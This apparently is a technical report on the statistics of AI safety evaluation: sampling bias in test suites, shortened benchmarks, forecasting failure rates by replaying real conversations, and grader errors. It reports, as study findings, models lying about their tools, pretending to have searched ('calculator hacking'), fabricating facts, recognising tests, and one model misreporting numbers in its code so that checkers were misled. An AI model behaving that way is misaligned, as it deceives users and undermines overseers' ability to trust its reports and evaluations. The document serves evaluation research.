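Testers can detect repetition from the suite itself if they have recorded which seed or template each prompt came from. Some seeds produce many failures and others none, and testers estimate *r* from this unevenness. Correcting for repetition widens the interval around the estimated failure rate but doesn't change the estimate. Selection bias does change the estimate, and testers can't detect it from the suite because the situations that would reveal the error are missing or too rare.

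A habit that runs through a generator's prompts falls between the two. If one generator wrote every prompt, the suite is a single cluster at the generator level, with no second cluster to compare it with. The habit then acts as a bias that no calculation on the existing results can reveal. Using several generators makes part of this bias visible as variation between their results, but any habit they all share stays hidden.

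Fixing the repetition alone can make false confidence worse. Suppose the true failure rate is 1%, but a suite chooses prompts in a biased way that gives 0.5% on average. With 200 seeds, 500 variants of each and a correlation of 0.3, a correct 95% interval would typically run from 0% to about 1.04%, which just includes the true rate. If the testers switch to 20,000 seeds with five variants of each, chosen in the same biased way, the interval shrinks to between 0.44% and 0.56%. The standard error is still correct, but the interval now excludes the true rate.

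## Experiments in which the right answer was known

Researchers can repeat the method of the Californian census simulation with AI data if every item in a dataset already has a grade, because they then know the true average. If they change only the sampling rule, any lasting difference in accuracy must come from that rule. Because the researchers also choose how strong the bias is, these experiments can show how a given bias affects an estimate, but not how biased real test suites are.

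### A biased sample of chatbot ratings

The experiment closest to a test suite is in *Prediction-Powered Smoothing and Validation for Disaggregated AI Evaluation* (Kawano, Li and Parker, 2026), by some of the statisticians behind the census simulation. They used PRISM, a collection of conversations between 1,500 people and 21 language models. The participants usually saw more than one response to a message, rated each from 1 to 100 and chose one to continue with. These ratings measure user satisfaction, not safety. The statisticians divided the 68,371 ratings into 63 groups by model and type of conversation.

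Under the sampling rule, a response that participants had chosen was only 0.54 times as likely to enter the sample as one they had rejected. A similar bias can arise in a deployed system, where conversations often reach a human reviewer because of a complaint or an automatic flag. Kawano and colleagues set the strength of the selection to give a bias typical of online opt-in survey panels. They then estimated average satisfaction as if the sample were random, and repeated the experiment 100 times.

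The sampling rule implies that chosen responses make up about 39% of the dataset but only 25% of the sample. Chosen responses had an average rating of 81.7, compared with 54.1 for the others, so the sample understated users' average satisfaction by nearly 4 points. With 5% of the responses sampled, the correlation between being in the sample and the rating had a magnitude of only 0.029. By Meng's formula, the sample of about 3,400 ratings was still no more accurate for estimating overall satisfaction than about 60 random ratings.

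Larger samples did not reduce the bias, and the share of 95% intervals that contained the true value fell well below 95%. A rough calculation shows how quickly this happens. With random sampling, the typical error for a group was 2.5 points when the sample contained 10% of the responses and 1.7 points when it contained 20%. If the bias is about 3.7 points in every group, the intervals should perform roughly as follows:

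| Share of responses sampled | Ratings per group | Standard error (points) | Bias (points) | Calculated share of 95% intervals containing the truth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 54 | 3.6 | −3.7 | about 80% |
| 10% | 109 | 2.5 | −3.7 | about 70% |
| 20% | 217 | 1.7 | −3.7 | about 40% |

The intervals for single groups contain the true value fairly often at first, but only because they are wide. For all 63 groups together, the bias is already more than seven standard errors at the 5% level, so an interval would almost never contain the true average. With random sampling, the group intervals contained the true value 95% of the time at both 10% and 20%.

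Weighting the responses could have corrected the bias here, because the sampling rule depended only on whether the participant had chosen the response. But reviewers of real conversations rarely know why each one reached them. An AI judge would not have helped much. The team asked GPT-5 nano, a small OpenAI model, to predict each participant's rating. Its predictions for chosen and rejected responses differed by only about 5 points, while the real ratings differed by about 28. Prediction-powered inference, which uses human grades to correct a model's predictions, does not remove the bias if the human grades come from a biased sample.

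Favouring rejected responses by almost two to one changed the average rating by only about 6%, because both kinds of response were common. A similar preference for failing conversations would nearly double a low failure rate.

### Subsets chosen with the help of earlier models

Running a full benchmark is expensive, so testers sometimes choose a small subset of its questions based on how earlier models answered all of them. They then use a new model's answers to the subset to predict its score on the full benchmark. *tinyBenchmarks* (2024) used 100 chosen questions to estimate scores on MMLU, a large test of general knowledge, with an average error below 2 percentage points. The right answer in such experiments is the score on the full benchmark, so even a perfect method would reproduce any bias in the benchmark.

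In *How Benchmark Prediction from Fewer Data Misses the Mark*, Zhang, Dorner and Hardt (2025) compared 11 methods on 19 benchmarks, none of which was built around rare safety failures. They first split the models at random, so that the new models resembled the earlier ones. With 50 questions per model, each of the other methods did better than a simple random average on more than half of the benchmarks. They then used the weakest half of the models to predict the scores of the strongest 30%, which is closer to what a developer faces when testing a new model. The table gives the average error in percentage points for four of the methods.

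| Method | Similar models, 50 questions | Stronger models, 50 questions | Stronger models, 100 questions | Stronger models, 200 questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of random questions | 4.8 | 4.6 | 3.1 | 2.0 |
| Random questions, with a regression fitted to earlier models | 2.9 | 13.6 | 12.1 | 11.1 |
| Chosen questions, with a *tinyBenchmarks* method | 3.3 | 4.7 | 3.4 | 2.5 |
| Random questions, with predictions corrected on the sample | 3.3 | 4.0 | 2.8 | 2.0 |

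The regression did well when the new models resembled the earlier ones and badly when they were stronger. It had learned how weaker models' answers to those questions related to their full scores, and that relationship no longer held for the stronger ones. Using four times as many questions cut the random average's error by more than half, but the regression's by less than a fifth. Both methods used a random sample of questions, so the regression's bias came from its prediction rule, not from how the questions were selected. As with a badly chosen sample, adding questions could not remove the bias.

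Only the last method in the table beat the random average overall when the new models were stronger. It predicts the new model's result on every question, then uses the sampled questions to estimate and remove the average error of those predictions. It did better on 18 of the 19 benchmarks, but its advantage was only about 13% with 50 questions and 2% with 200.

Ranking models is a different task, because errors that the models share cancel out. In *How Reliable is Language Model Micro-Benchmarking?*, Yauney, Warraich and Swayamdipta (2025) examined how far apart two models' scores on a full benchmark must be for a subset of its questions to rank them correctly at least 80% of the time. With ten MMLU questions, the gap had to be 20 points if the questions were chosen at random and 12.5 points if they were chosen by the *tinyBenchmarks* method. With 500 questions, it was 2 points for both.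 Across the three larger benchmarks they studied, random selection was competitive with the other methods once the subset had about 250 questions.

Of the methods tested, Anchor Points was the best with very few questions and the worst with 1,000. It sorts the questions into clusters and takes one question from each. When it made 1,000 clusters from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, 47% of the clusters contained a single question, while the largest tenth of the clusters contained half of all the questions. Each question taken from a large cluster therefore represented many others, and Yauney and colleagues suspect that this is why the method stopped improving.

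They also show why comparisons may need a large sample even when the sampling is fair. Among 32 models of similar size, 51% of pairs differed by no more than 5 points on MMLU-Pro, and none of the methods could reliably rank those pairs with 25 questions. Even with 1,000 questions, most methods could not reliably rank the 21% of pairs that were within 2 points of each other.

### Shortened safety benchmarks

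Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory*, tried to shorten six safety benchmarks. Item response theory, a method from educational testing, gives each model an ability *θ* (here, how safely it behaves) and each test item a difficulty *b* and a discrimination *a*, which is how sharply the item separates safer models from less safe ones. It estimates these numbers from past results by assuming that

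probability of a safe response = 1 / (1 + exp(−*a*(*θ* − *b*)))

An item's information about a model is *a*² × *P* × (1 − *P*), where *a* is how well the item discriminates between models of different ability and *P* is the probability that the model passes it. An item is therefore most useful when it discriminates well and the model is about equally likely to pass or fail. The adaptive version of the test estimates the model's ability after each response, then picks the remaining item with the most information.

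To check the method, the team set aside ten models at a time, ranked them using a few items, and compared the result with their ranking on the full benchmark. A rank correlation of 1 means the two orders are identical. The table shows the smallest subset they tried at which the adaptive test reached a correlation of 0.90. On SafetyBench, it never reached 0.90.

| Benchmark | Items | Items used | Rank correlation, adaptive | Rank correlation, random items |
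|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIR-Bench 2024 | 5,694 | 6 | 0.91 | 0.73 |
| Anthropic Red Team | 1,000 | 51 | 0.91 | 0.78 |
| HarmBench | 400 | 17 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| SafetyBench | 11,435 | over 3,000 | 0.82 | 0.97 |
| SimpleSafetyTests | 100 | 20 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| WMDP (biology) | 1,273 | 78 | 0.90 | 0.86 |

On the five benchmarks where the adaptive test reached 0.90, it used between 80% and 99.9% fewer items. Random selection did slightly better on HarmBench and much better on SafetyBench, where it needed only about 556 items. On AIR-Bench, the adaptive test's advantage had almost disappeared by 38 items, when its correlation was 0.94 and random selection's was 0.93. Much of the reduction there comes from redundancy in the benchmark, which also lets random selection use fewer items.

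A rank correlation of 0.90 still allows many mistakes. If the first model in a ranking of ten swapped places with the second, the third with the fourth and so on, the correlation would be 0.94. The team also chose the ten models at random, so these were similar to the models used to estimate the item parameters. Zhang and colleagues found that methods of this kind work best when the models are similar in this way. The safety study did not test whether its savings hold for models much safer or more capable than earlier ones.

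These shortened tests are also poorly suited to finding new failures. They favour items on which earlier models disagreed, and before choosing the fixed subsets, Spagliardi and colleagues discarded items on which nearly all the models had behaved the same way. Such items don't help rank the earlier models, but a new model might be the first to fail one. The method also assumes that safety is a single trait, but the team notes that a model may refuse direct harmful requests and still be vulnerable to instructions hidden in the material it reads.

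Whole benchmarks can be redundant in the same way. In *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (Zeng and Papailiopoulos, 2026), a model's scores on five benchmarks predicted its other published scores with a median error of 3.93 points. For 27 newly released models, predicted from five known scores and data from before each release, the median error was 4.83 points. An error of that size may be acceptable when deciding whether to run another mathematics test, but it is far too large for measuring a failure rate of 1%. Zeng and Papailiopoulos warn that running a benchmark can reveal where a model fails even when the overall score was predictable.

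### Coverage in generated training data

Adding generated examples may help because of their number or because they cover more kinds of situation. Checkervarty (2026) separated these effects in *Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs*. Activation probes are small classifiers that read a language model's internal activity and flag, for example, a harmful reply. Developers usually train these probes on conversations written by another model.

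The study trained probes to recognise high-stakes situations, replies that could harm a person, and replies that follow the user's instructions. Each training set had 10 to 590 generated conversations, and the study tested the probes on 14 separate sets of labelled conversations. AI models supplied the labels, and people checked part of the data. For each test set, Checkervarty estimated how many training conversations gave a probe half of its eventual improvement. The median was 22 for high-stakes situations and for harmful replies, but 164 for instruction following.

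Instruction following needed most of its extra data because examples of one kind of conversation did little to teach the probe about the others. When Checkervarty trained probes only on conversations of the same kind as the test set, half of the improvement took about 11 conversations for instruction following and 7 for the other two, a much smaller difference. When the training set contained every kind except the one tested, the high-stakes probes kept 95% of their improvement and the harmful-reply probes 90%, but the instruction probes kept only about two thirds. Experiments with real conversations gave the same order.

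Scores also depended on the instructions given to the generator. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, instruction probes trained on 590 conversations averaged 0.71 when the instructions described only the concept, and 0.84 when they also listed the kinds of conversation in the tests. With Llama 3.3 70B as the generator and instructions that described only the concept, the score fell from 0.78 with 80 training conversations to 0.71 with 590.

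This evidence applies to test suites only by analogy, because the generated conversations were training data, not test items. A probe can sometimes recognise a kind of conversation that was absent from its training data, but a suite that omits a kind of situation gives a biased failure rate unless the model happens to fail as often there as in the situations tested. The results on small numbers of conversations per kind don't carry over to test suites at all. A probe may learn half of what it can about one kind from ten conversations, but a model that fails in 1% of such conversations has a 90% chance of passing all ten.

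## How test results compare with behaviour after release

Once a model is in use, its developer can grade a random sample of real conversations to check how accurate the earlier test results were. OpenAI, which develops ChatGPT, has published the most direct comparison of this kind. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) forecast how often three of OpenAI's models would misbehave and compared the forecasts with the rates observed after release. They also report the same models' scores on one of OpenAI's regular safety suites, so readers can work out how far those scores were from the observed rates.

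### Replaying real conversations

The method, Deployment Simulation, uses real conversations instead of invented prompts. The team picks users' messages at random from recent conversations with the current model, deletes everything after each one, and has the unreleased model write the next reply. An automated audit searches these replies for untracked kinds of misbehaviour. Another model, GPT-5 Thinking, grades them for the tracked kinds, and the share it flags in each category is the forecast for that category after release. Once the new model is released, the team applies the same grading instructions to real conversations with it and compares the two rates.

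The same grader produces both rates, so comparing them can reveal problems with the choice of conversations or the replay, but not with the grading. If the grader misses half of all lies, it will probably miss about half in both sets of conversations.

The study used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. About 700,000 were with GPT-5.4 and about 200,000 each with GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. The study covered 20 categories of misbehaviour. Eleven were kinds of forbidden or harmful content, such as harassment, and most of the other nine were kinds of dishonesty, such as inventing web search results. All 20 were rare, with GPT-5.4's rates ranging from about 2 to 322 per 100,000 replies.

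The target population included only people who let OpenAI use their conversations to improve its models. Williams and colleagues also left out temporary chats, business accounts, conversations with attached files, the coding tool Codex and other companies' products built on the models. The sample can't show how often the models misbehave in the uses it excludes.

### Prompts chosen because earlier models had failed

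The suite used for comparison, Challenging Prompts, is the one that OpenAI builds from real conversations its earlier models handled badly. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) repeats the warning that error rates on these prompts don't represent ordinary use. The study provides the figures needed to calculate the representation ratio, *k* (the suite's failure rate divided by the real one). For GPT-5.4, they give:

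| Category | Failures on Challenging Prompts | Failures in use, per 100,000 replies | Approximate *k* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graphic violence | 16.9% | 13.7 | 1,230 |
| Self-harm | 1.3% | 3.7 | 350 |
| Harassment | 21.0% | 63.4 | 330 |
| Sexual content involving minors | 3.4% | 12.3 | 280 |
| Violent wrongdoing | 2.9% | 15.9 | 180 |
| Hate | 5.7% | 39.0 | 150 |
| Sexual content | 6.7% | 110.2 | 60 |
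| Non-violent wrongdoing | 0.0% | 11.4 | 0 |
| Extremism | 0.0% | 4.6 | 0 |

In the first seven categories, the suite overstates the everyday failure rate by a factor of 60 to 1,230. As a direct estimate of that rate, it would be less useful in each category than one random conversation. In the last two, it recorded no failures although the model did fail in use, so even a suite built from past failures can understate the rate in some categories. The zeros may partly reflect luck, since a small suite can easily miss an uncommon failure, and OpenAI may not have graded the two sets in exactly the same way.

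The ratio also varied between models. For non-violent wrongdoing, *k* was about 370 for GPT-5, 690 for GPT-5.1, 580 for GPT-5.2 and zero for GPT-5.4. Using an earlier ratio to convert GPT-5.4's score into an everyday rate would have predicted no failures.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) reports a failure rate of 17.8% on harassment prompts and an estimated 0.056% in ordinary conversations, about 320 times lower. The second figure comes from a simulation, and the card states that such estimates sometimes have "significant biases".

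### Predicting which way a rate will move

Williams and colleagues also tested whether Challenging Prompts could show if a new model was better or worse than the last. They examined the nine categories in the table across three changes of model, from GPT-5 to GPT-5.1, GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4. In 13 of the 27 cases, the real rate rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of those 13 (92%), and Challenging Prompts in 7 (54%).

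The two methods gave different answers in only five of the 13 cases, and the simulation was right in all five. Three of these concerned extremism, where every model had scored a perfect 0.0% on Challenging Prompts, so the suite could not show whether extremist content would rise or fall. The other two concerned violent wrongdoing. Without the extremism cases, the simulation was right in 9 out of 10 and Challenging Prompts in 7 out of 10, a much smaller gap. But a suite that gives every model a perfect score is a real problem, and this one missed a rise in extremist content from 0.8 to 4.6 per 100,000 replies. For the 14 smaller changes, neither method did much better than guessing, with the simulation right on 8 and Challenging Prompts on 9.

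### Predicting the rate itself

The team's main test of the rates used GPT-5.4. To make the comparison fair, they first converted the Challenging Prompts scores into everyday rates, using the relationship between the two in the three earlier models. The simulation's estimate was still better in 6 of 9 categories. If neither method were better, an average advantage at least as large as the simulation's would arise by chance about 5% of the time (*p* = 0.047).

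This evidence is weaker than it looks because the team changed its analysis during the study. It registered its first forecasts on 6 March 2026, before GPT-5.4 came out, and these were better than the suite's in 7 of 9 categories (*p* = 0.13). After the release, but before looking at the results, the team improved the simulation and registered new forecasts, which were better in 8 of 9 (*p* = 0.006). The team then found a mistake in its calculations for Challenging Prompts. Correcting it made the suite more accurate and produced the final figures. Williams and colleagues therefore say the result should not count as confirmatory.

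They also compared the simulation with the simplest possible forecast, that every rate would stay where it had been for GPT-5.2. They scored each forecast by how improbable it made the actual outcome:

score = −[*p* × ln(*q*) + (1 − *p*) × ln(1 − *q*)]

Here *p* is the rate observed after release and *q* is the forecast. Lower scores are better, and the best possible forecast is *q* = *p*. In 11 of 20 categories, the simulation scored better than a forecast that nothing would change, but its average score was slightly worse, so the study found no overall gain from the simulation (p-value 0.66).

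Williams and colleagues point out that the simulation was more accurate than a forecast of no change in 8 of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5. These categories matter most, but selecting them afterwards favours the simulation, because a forecast of no change must be wrong by at least a factor of 1.5 in each of them. Before release, nobody knows which categories will change this much.

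The table shows some of the best and worst forecasts, in failures per 100,000 replies. The last column uses the earlier formula, which divides the variance of the outcome by the squared error.

| Category | GPT-5.2 in use | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in use | Equivalent number of random conversations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 | no visible bias |
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 | no visible bias |
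| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 | about 20,000 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 | about 8,800 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 | about 3,100 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 | about 840 |

The simulation did best on lying about tools, where the rate tripled and the forecast matched the new level almost exactly. Its largest relative error was on calculator hacking, in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as though it had searched for something. The real rate was 21 times the forecast. Although the simulation drew on about 200,000 conversations with GPT-5.2, its forecast for this category was only as accurate as an estimate from about 3,100 random conversations with GPT-5.4. Assuming no change in the rate would have been as accurate as an estimate from about 6,000.

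The forecast for fabricated facts was off by a factor of only 2.5, but it was even less useful than the one for calculator hacking. Fabricated facts are about nine times as common, so a small random sample is enough to estimate their rate fairly well.

Across all the forecasts for the three models, the correlation between predicted and actual rates was 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. A high correlation is weak evidence of accuracy here, because some categories are a hundred times as common as others, and any method that roughly separates common categories from rare ones will score well. For GPT-5.4, the published rates give a correlation of 0.88 for the simulation and 0.87 for the assumption of no change.

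### Why the forecasts missed

A forecast can go wrong because people use the new model differently from the old one, or because the replay doesn't reproduce the conditions of real use. To separate these causes, Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.4 replay its own conversations. Because the model and conversations were unchanged, any large gap between the rates in replay and in real use had to come from the replay. They also measured the effect of changes in what people ask by comparing this replay with one in which GPT-5.4 continued conversations from GPT-5.2.

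The replay caused most of the largest errors, including the one for calculator hacking. Williams and colleagues estimate that, with a perfect replay, the worst forecast would have been off by a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21. They suspect that the main cause was a difference, since fixed, between the software that produced the test replies and the software that runs ChatGPT. The figure of 3,100 conversations therefore mostly reflects the imperfect simulation and very little selection bias, but the error matters just as much to someone relying on the forecast. Even a forecast that is too low by a factor of 2.5 is only as useful as a random sample of conversations large enough to contain about three failures.

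The conversations also change over time. In a typical category, the failure rate varied more from week to week under a single model than between successive models. Changes to ChatGPT's standing instructions may explain part of this. Still, even a random sample of past conversations may not represent future ones, and Williams and colleagues suggest that using only the most recent conversations would reduce the error.

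OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), which announced the method, reports a median error of a factor of 1.5, with the worst errors roughly ten times larger. It describes the method as a supplement to deliberate attacks on a model, not a replacement, because the method can't be expected to measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages.

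OpenAI has since changed how it uses the forecasts. Its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) compares a simulation of the new model with a simulation of the existing one, so that errors common to both cancel out. The replay of the existing model was typically off by a factor of only 1.2. The card doesn't check the earlier forecasts for GPT-5.5 against real use, because OpenAI had changed the simulation too much for a fair comparison. Such changes can improve a forecasting method quickly without building up a record of tested forecasts.

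Replaying the work of AI agents is harder. A coding agent may make hundreds of tool calls that read or change files, and running an unreleased model on live systems could cause the harm that the test is meant to predict. Williams and colleagues instead had another model simulate the tools' responses, using about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI staff. They gave this model the original session, a copy of the code, a database of past tool responses and read-only access to outside services. A judge model then saw a real and a simulated continuation of the same session and had to pick the real one. The judge chose the simulation 11.6% of the time when the simulating model had none of this help and 49.5% when it had all of it, which is about what guessing would produce. The team had tuned the simulation against this judge, so another judge might find differences that this one missed.

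The audit for new kinds of misbehaviour has had only one real test. Calculator hacking first appeared with GPT-5.1, and when Williams and colleagues later ran the audit on a simulation of that release, it found the behaviour. That is encouraging, but the audit's ability to find rarer behaviours is less certain. It found nothing new in the 700,000 real conversations with GPT-5.4. This rules out new kinds of misbehaviour more common than about 3 in 100,000 replies if the audit never misses a behaviour that occurs at least ten times, but one success with a behaviour that was fairly common in GPT-5.1 is weak evidence for that assumption.

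### Whether the model could tell it was a test

Another advantage of real conversations over invented ones is that they don't look like tests. Williams and colleagues measured this in three ways with GPT-5.2. They asked a separate copy of the model to judge whether each transcript came from a test. They also searched the model's written reasoning for statements that someone was testing it, and for any mention of how others might grade or monitor it.

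| Source of the transcripts | Judged to be a test | Reasoning mentions being tested | Reasoning about grading or monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real conversations | 5.38% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Deployment Simulation | 5.12% | 0.007% | 0.076% |
| Tests for scheming | 99.99% | 26.80% | 61.87% |
| Tests for cheating on tasks | 100% | 1.20% | 76.03% |
| Four tests of ability | 98.9% to 100% | 0% | 0.84% to 29.06% |

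The simulated conversations were close to the real ones on all three measures, while the copy of GPT-5.2 recognised nearly every ordinary test as a test. It seems to have relied mostly on obvious clues, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file with a typical test name. When it mistook a real conversation for a test, the user was often trying out the model or asking for help with schoolwork.

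The 26.80% figure for scheming (covertly working against the people in charge) depends heavily on the mix of tests. One scenario, about sabotaging a safety evaluation, supplied about 6,000 of the 10,000 transcripts, and the model mentioned being tested in 43.68% of them. It never mentioned being tested in eight of the other 14 scenarios. If all 15 scenarios counted equally, the figure would be about 4.5%, still about 250 times the rate in real conversations.

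These results show that the model could recognise the tests, and sometimes did so unprompted, but not how much this changed its behaviour. Measuring that would require comparing how it behaves in the same situation with and without the clues.

### What outsiders can learn from public conversations

Researchers outside the companies can't sample private conversations, but they can use public collections such as LMSYS-Chat-1M. Kaur compared the prompts in AdvBench and HarmBench with 9,089 real user queries from that collection, using one measure of similarity based on shared words and another based on meaning. On both measures, prompts within each benchmark were more than three times as similar to each other (0.18 to 0.19) as to the real queries (about 0.056). The two benchmarks were also about as different from each other as from the real queries, so agreement between them would not show that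 either represents real use.

Kaur cautions that LMSYS-Chat-1M records ordinary use rather than attacks. The prompts in AdvBench and HarmBench are meant to imitate attacks, so they could be close to real ones while being far from everyday questions. Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attacks that could show whether they are, and considers building one more urgent than enlarging the benchmarks. Similarity scores also can't be converted into a representation ratio, because two sets of prompts can differ in wording and still produce the same failure rate.

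Checking the failure rates themselves requires private data, and OpenAI has done this for one public collection, WildChat, which dates from 2023 and 2024. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026), who also worked on Deployment Simulation, replayed about 100,000 WildChat conversations and had five OpenAI models write new final replies. They compared the failure rates in these replies with their best estimates from private ChatGPT data.

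Despite their age, the public conversations gave predicted rates that were, on average, within a factor of about three of the real ones for the three newest models. With WildChat conversations, GPT-5.1 also showed calculator hacking at about the rate seen in real use, although the original conversations came from models that didn't do this. Individual predictions were much less reliable, and covering 95% of them takes a margin of about a factor of 11 in either direction.

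Williams and colleagues report that their forecasts were off by an average factor of 1.75 with recent private conversations and 2.44 with WildChat. Suppose a failure occurs 30 times per 100,000 replies. A forecast of 10, three times too low, is about as accurate as an estimate from 7,500 random conversations, and a forecast of 90, three times too high, is about as accurate as one from 830. Both samples are far smaller than the 100,000 conversations that the team replayed, but either forecast would be useful to an outsider who has no other way to estimate the rate.

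The predictions were far less accurate for failures connected with agents, such as lying about tools or falsely claiming to have finished a task. Sheahan and Carroll found that errors in these six categories were about 37 times as large as in the others. WildChat contains few conversations that resemble agents' work. About two thirds of the sampled conversations had no more than two messages from the user, and 3% were a single greeting. The real rates in this comparison came from ChatGPT, where agents' work is much less common than in Codex, so the predictions might be even worse for coding agents.

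Sheahan and Carroll also used WildChat to compare companies. They gave 10,000 of its prompts to 15 models from four companies and asked GPT-5.4 Thinking to flag any reply it considered misaligned, without telling it which model had written the reply. Eleven of these models also had published scores from Anthropic's Petri. For those 11, the WildChat and Petri rankings had a rank correlation of 0.97 and put 53 of the 55 possible pairs of models in the same order.

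This is surprising, because Petri's scenarios are invented and designed to provoke serious misbehaviour, while WildChat is mostly short, everyday chat. Sheahan and Carroll offer two explanations but don't know which is right. Ordinary conversations may reveal a general tendency that also governs how a model behaves when the stakes are high. Or common faults, such as making things up or agreeing too readily, may largely determine Petri's overall score, in which case the match between the two measures reveals little about rare and serious failures. A third possibility is that newer models do better on both measures, which would produce a similar order even if the two measured different things.

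The ranking itself is also open to doubt, because an OpenAI model was judging OpenAI's models and may have favoured replies that follow its own company's rules. The order hardly changed with a different judge, but that was an OpenAI model too. The researchers also had to infer the names of some models in the Petri results from their release dates. The agreement still supports using either method to compare models' general behaviour, but it is not evidence that either method measures how often a model fails.

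## When the recorded result is itself wrong

Neither Meng's formula nor OpenAI's comparison of simulated and real conversations can reveal a grader's consistent mistakes. If "recorded rate" means the failure rate that testers would write down, a suite's total error has two parts:

total error = (recorded rate in the suite − recorded rate across the whole population) + (recorded rate across the whole population − true failure rate)

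The first part is selection error, which Meng's formula describes and random sampling keeps small. The second part would remain even if testers ran every situation in the target population. It arises when the grader or the test item is wrong, or when the model behaves differently because it recognises the test.

### Why rare failures need an unusually good grader

A grader makes two kinds of mistake. Its detection rate, *d*, is the share of real failures that it flags, and its false-alarm rate, *a*, is the share of harmless replies that it flags. Together they determine what the suite reports:

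observed rate = *p* × *d* + (1 − *p*) × *a*

Suppose a model fails in 0.1% of its replies, and the grader catches 80% of failures but wrongly flags 1% of harmless replies. Out of 100,000 replies, the grader flags 80 of the 100 failures and 999 of the 99,900 harmless replies. The suite reports a failure rate of 1.08%, nearly eleven times the true rate, and 93% of the flagged replies are harmless. The usual margin of error is ±0.06 percentage points, and a million prompts would reduce it to ±0.02 around the same wrong value. With either suite, the estimated failure rate is off by about as much as a typical estimate from only 10 randomly chosen, correctly graded replies.

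The same grader does much better when failures are common:

| True failure rate | Observed rate | Share of flagged replies that are real failures |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 8.9% | 90% |
| 1% | 1.79% | 45% |
| 0.1% | 1.08% | 7% |
| 0.01% | 1.01% | 0.8% |

False alarms keep the reported failure rate from falling below about 1%. If a developer cut the model's true failure rate from 0.1% to 0.01%, the reported rate would fall only from 1.08% to 1.01%.

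A false-alarm rate of 1% is not a pessimistic assumption. Larsen's grader labelled five identical answers to each of 154 prompts, and its labels were inconsistent for 9 of those prompts. Each inconsistent set must contain at least one wrong label, so at least 1.2% of the 770 labels were wrong, not counting any mistakes the grader made consistently. Some of these errors may have confused partial help with full help, which matters less than confusing help with a refusal.

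The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) checked its automated cheating detector against cases people identified by hand, to estimate how many it missed. It also revised the detector several times to reduce false alarms, and treats the resulting counts as lower bounds. That is reasonable if the remaining false alarms are fewer than the missed cases. The example above has 999 false alarms and 20 missed failures, so the count is far too high.

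Comparisons between models are more reliable only if the grader treats the models alike. Suppose two models both fail in 0.1% of conversations, but the second model's style leads the grader to wrongly flag 1.2% of its harmless replies, compared with 1% of the first model's. With 1,000 prompts each, the difference of 0.2 percentage points is less than half a standard error, too small to be taken as evidence of a real difference. With 100,000 prompts each, it is about four standard errors, and the second model looks clearly less safe.

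*How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) found in simulations that significance tests on raw scores from model graders produce too many false findings. For many measures of agreement on numeric scores, the risk was highest when the model and human graders agreed almost perfectly. This is probably because a very consistent grader adds little random noise, so even a slight systematic preference can produce a significant result. High agreement with humans is therefore weak evidence that a small difference between models is real.

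### Correcting the grader with human grades

To correct the model grader's average, testers usually have people grade a random subset of the suite's replies as well. They subtract the model's grade from the human grade for each reply in the subset, then add the average difference to the model grader's average for the whole suite. This is the simplest form of prediction-powered inference. It removes the grader's bias if the human grades are right, but its precision depends heavily on the size of the subset.

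With 1,000 human grades in the example, the corrected estimate would be right on average, but its standard error would be 0.32 percentage points, more than three times the failure rate. The standard error from the human grades alone would be 0.10 points. Adding the model's grades makes the estimate worse because the number of false alarms in the subset varies so much by chance. Better versions of the method give a poor grader less weight. Arawjo recommends a squared correlation of at least 0.4 between human and model grades, and considers a grader below 0.2 too poor to use. The grader in the example labels 99% of replies correctly, but its squared correlation is only about 0.06.

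When failures are rare, people can estimate the failure rate better by checking every flagged reply and a random sample of the others. In this example, they would read 1,079 flagged replies and confirm 80 failures. If they also read 5,000 unflagged replies and found no failures, they could use the rule of three to estimate that no more than about 60 failures were missed in the whole suite. The failure rate would then be between 0.08% and about 0.14%. If they instead read the same total number of replies chosen at random from the whole suite, they would find only about six failures.

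Human checks can go wrong too. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) describes skimming runs in which a grader had accused Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 of cheating. The model's account was convincing enough that the grader seemed to be wrong. A closer look showed that the model had misreported numbers in its code, and the difference mattered. People who check a grader therefore need to look at what the model did instead of relying on its summary.

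### Faulty test items

Even a perfect grader gives a wrong result if the test item is broken. The best-documented cases come from tests of ability. *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (Truong, Tu and colleagues, 2025) cites an earlier audit that judged about 5% of the questions invalid in GSM8K, a widely used set of school mathematics problems. After the benchmark was revised, the model DeepSeek-R1 moved from third from the bottom to second from the top. When strong models answer nearly every valid question correctly, the invalid ones can determine how the models rank.

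How much faulty items distort a safety suite's measured failure rate depends on the kind of fault. If 5% of the supposedly harmful requests are in fact harmless, no reply to them could count as a failure, and the measured rate falls by only a twentieth of its value. Items where any sensible reply is scored as a failure distort the rate far more. If one seed out of 200 has this fault, its 500 variants make up 0.5% of a suite of 100,000 prompts, and a model with a true failure rate of 0.1% scores about 0.6%. Generating more variants of every seed would leave the faulty share at 0.5%.

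Truong and colleagues propose a way to find such items without reading them all. If a benchmark's average score sums up a model's ability, models that do well overall should be more likely to pass each item, so an item that better models tend to fail is suspicious. The team used this test and two related statistics to flag items in nine benchmarks of ability and safety, which experts then reviewed. In the best case, 84% of the flagged items had evident flaws.

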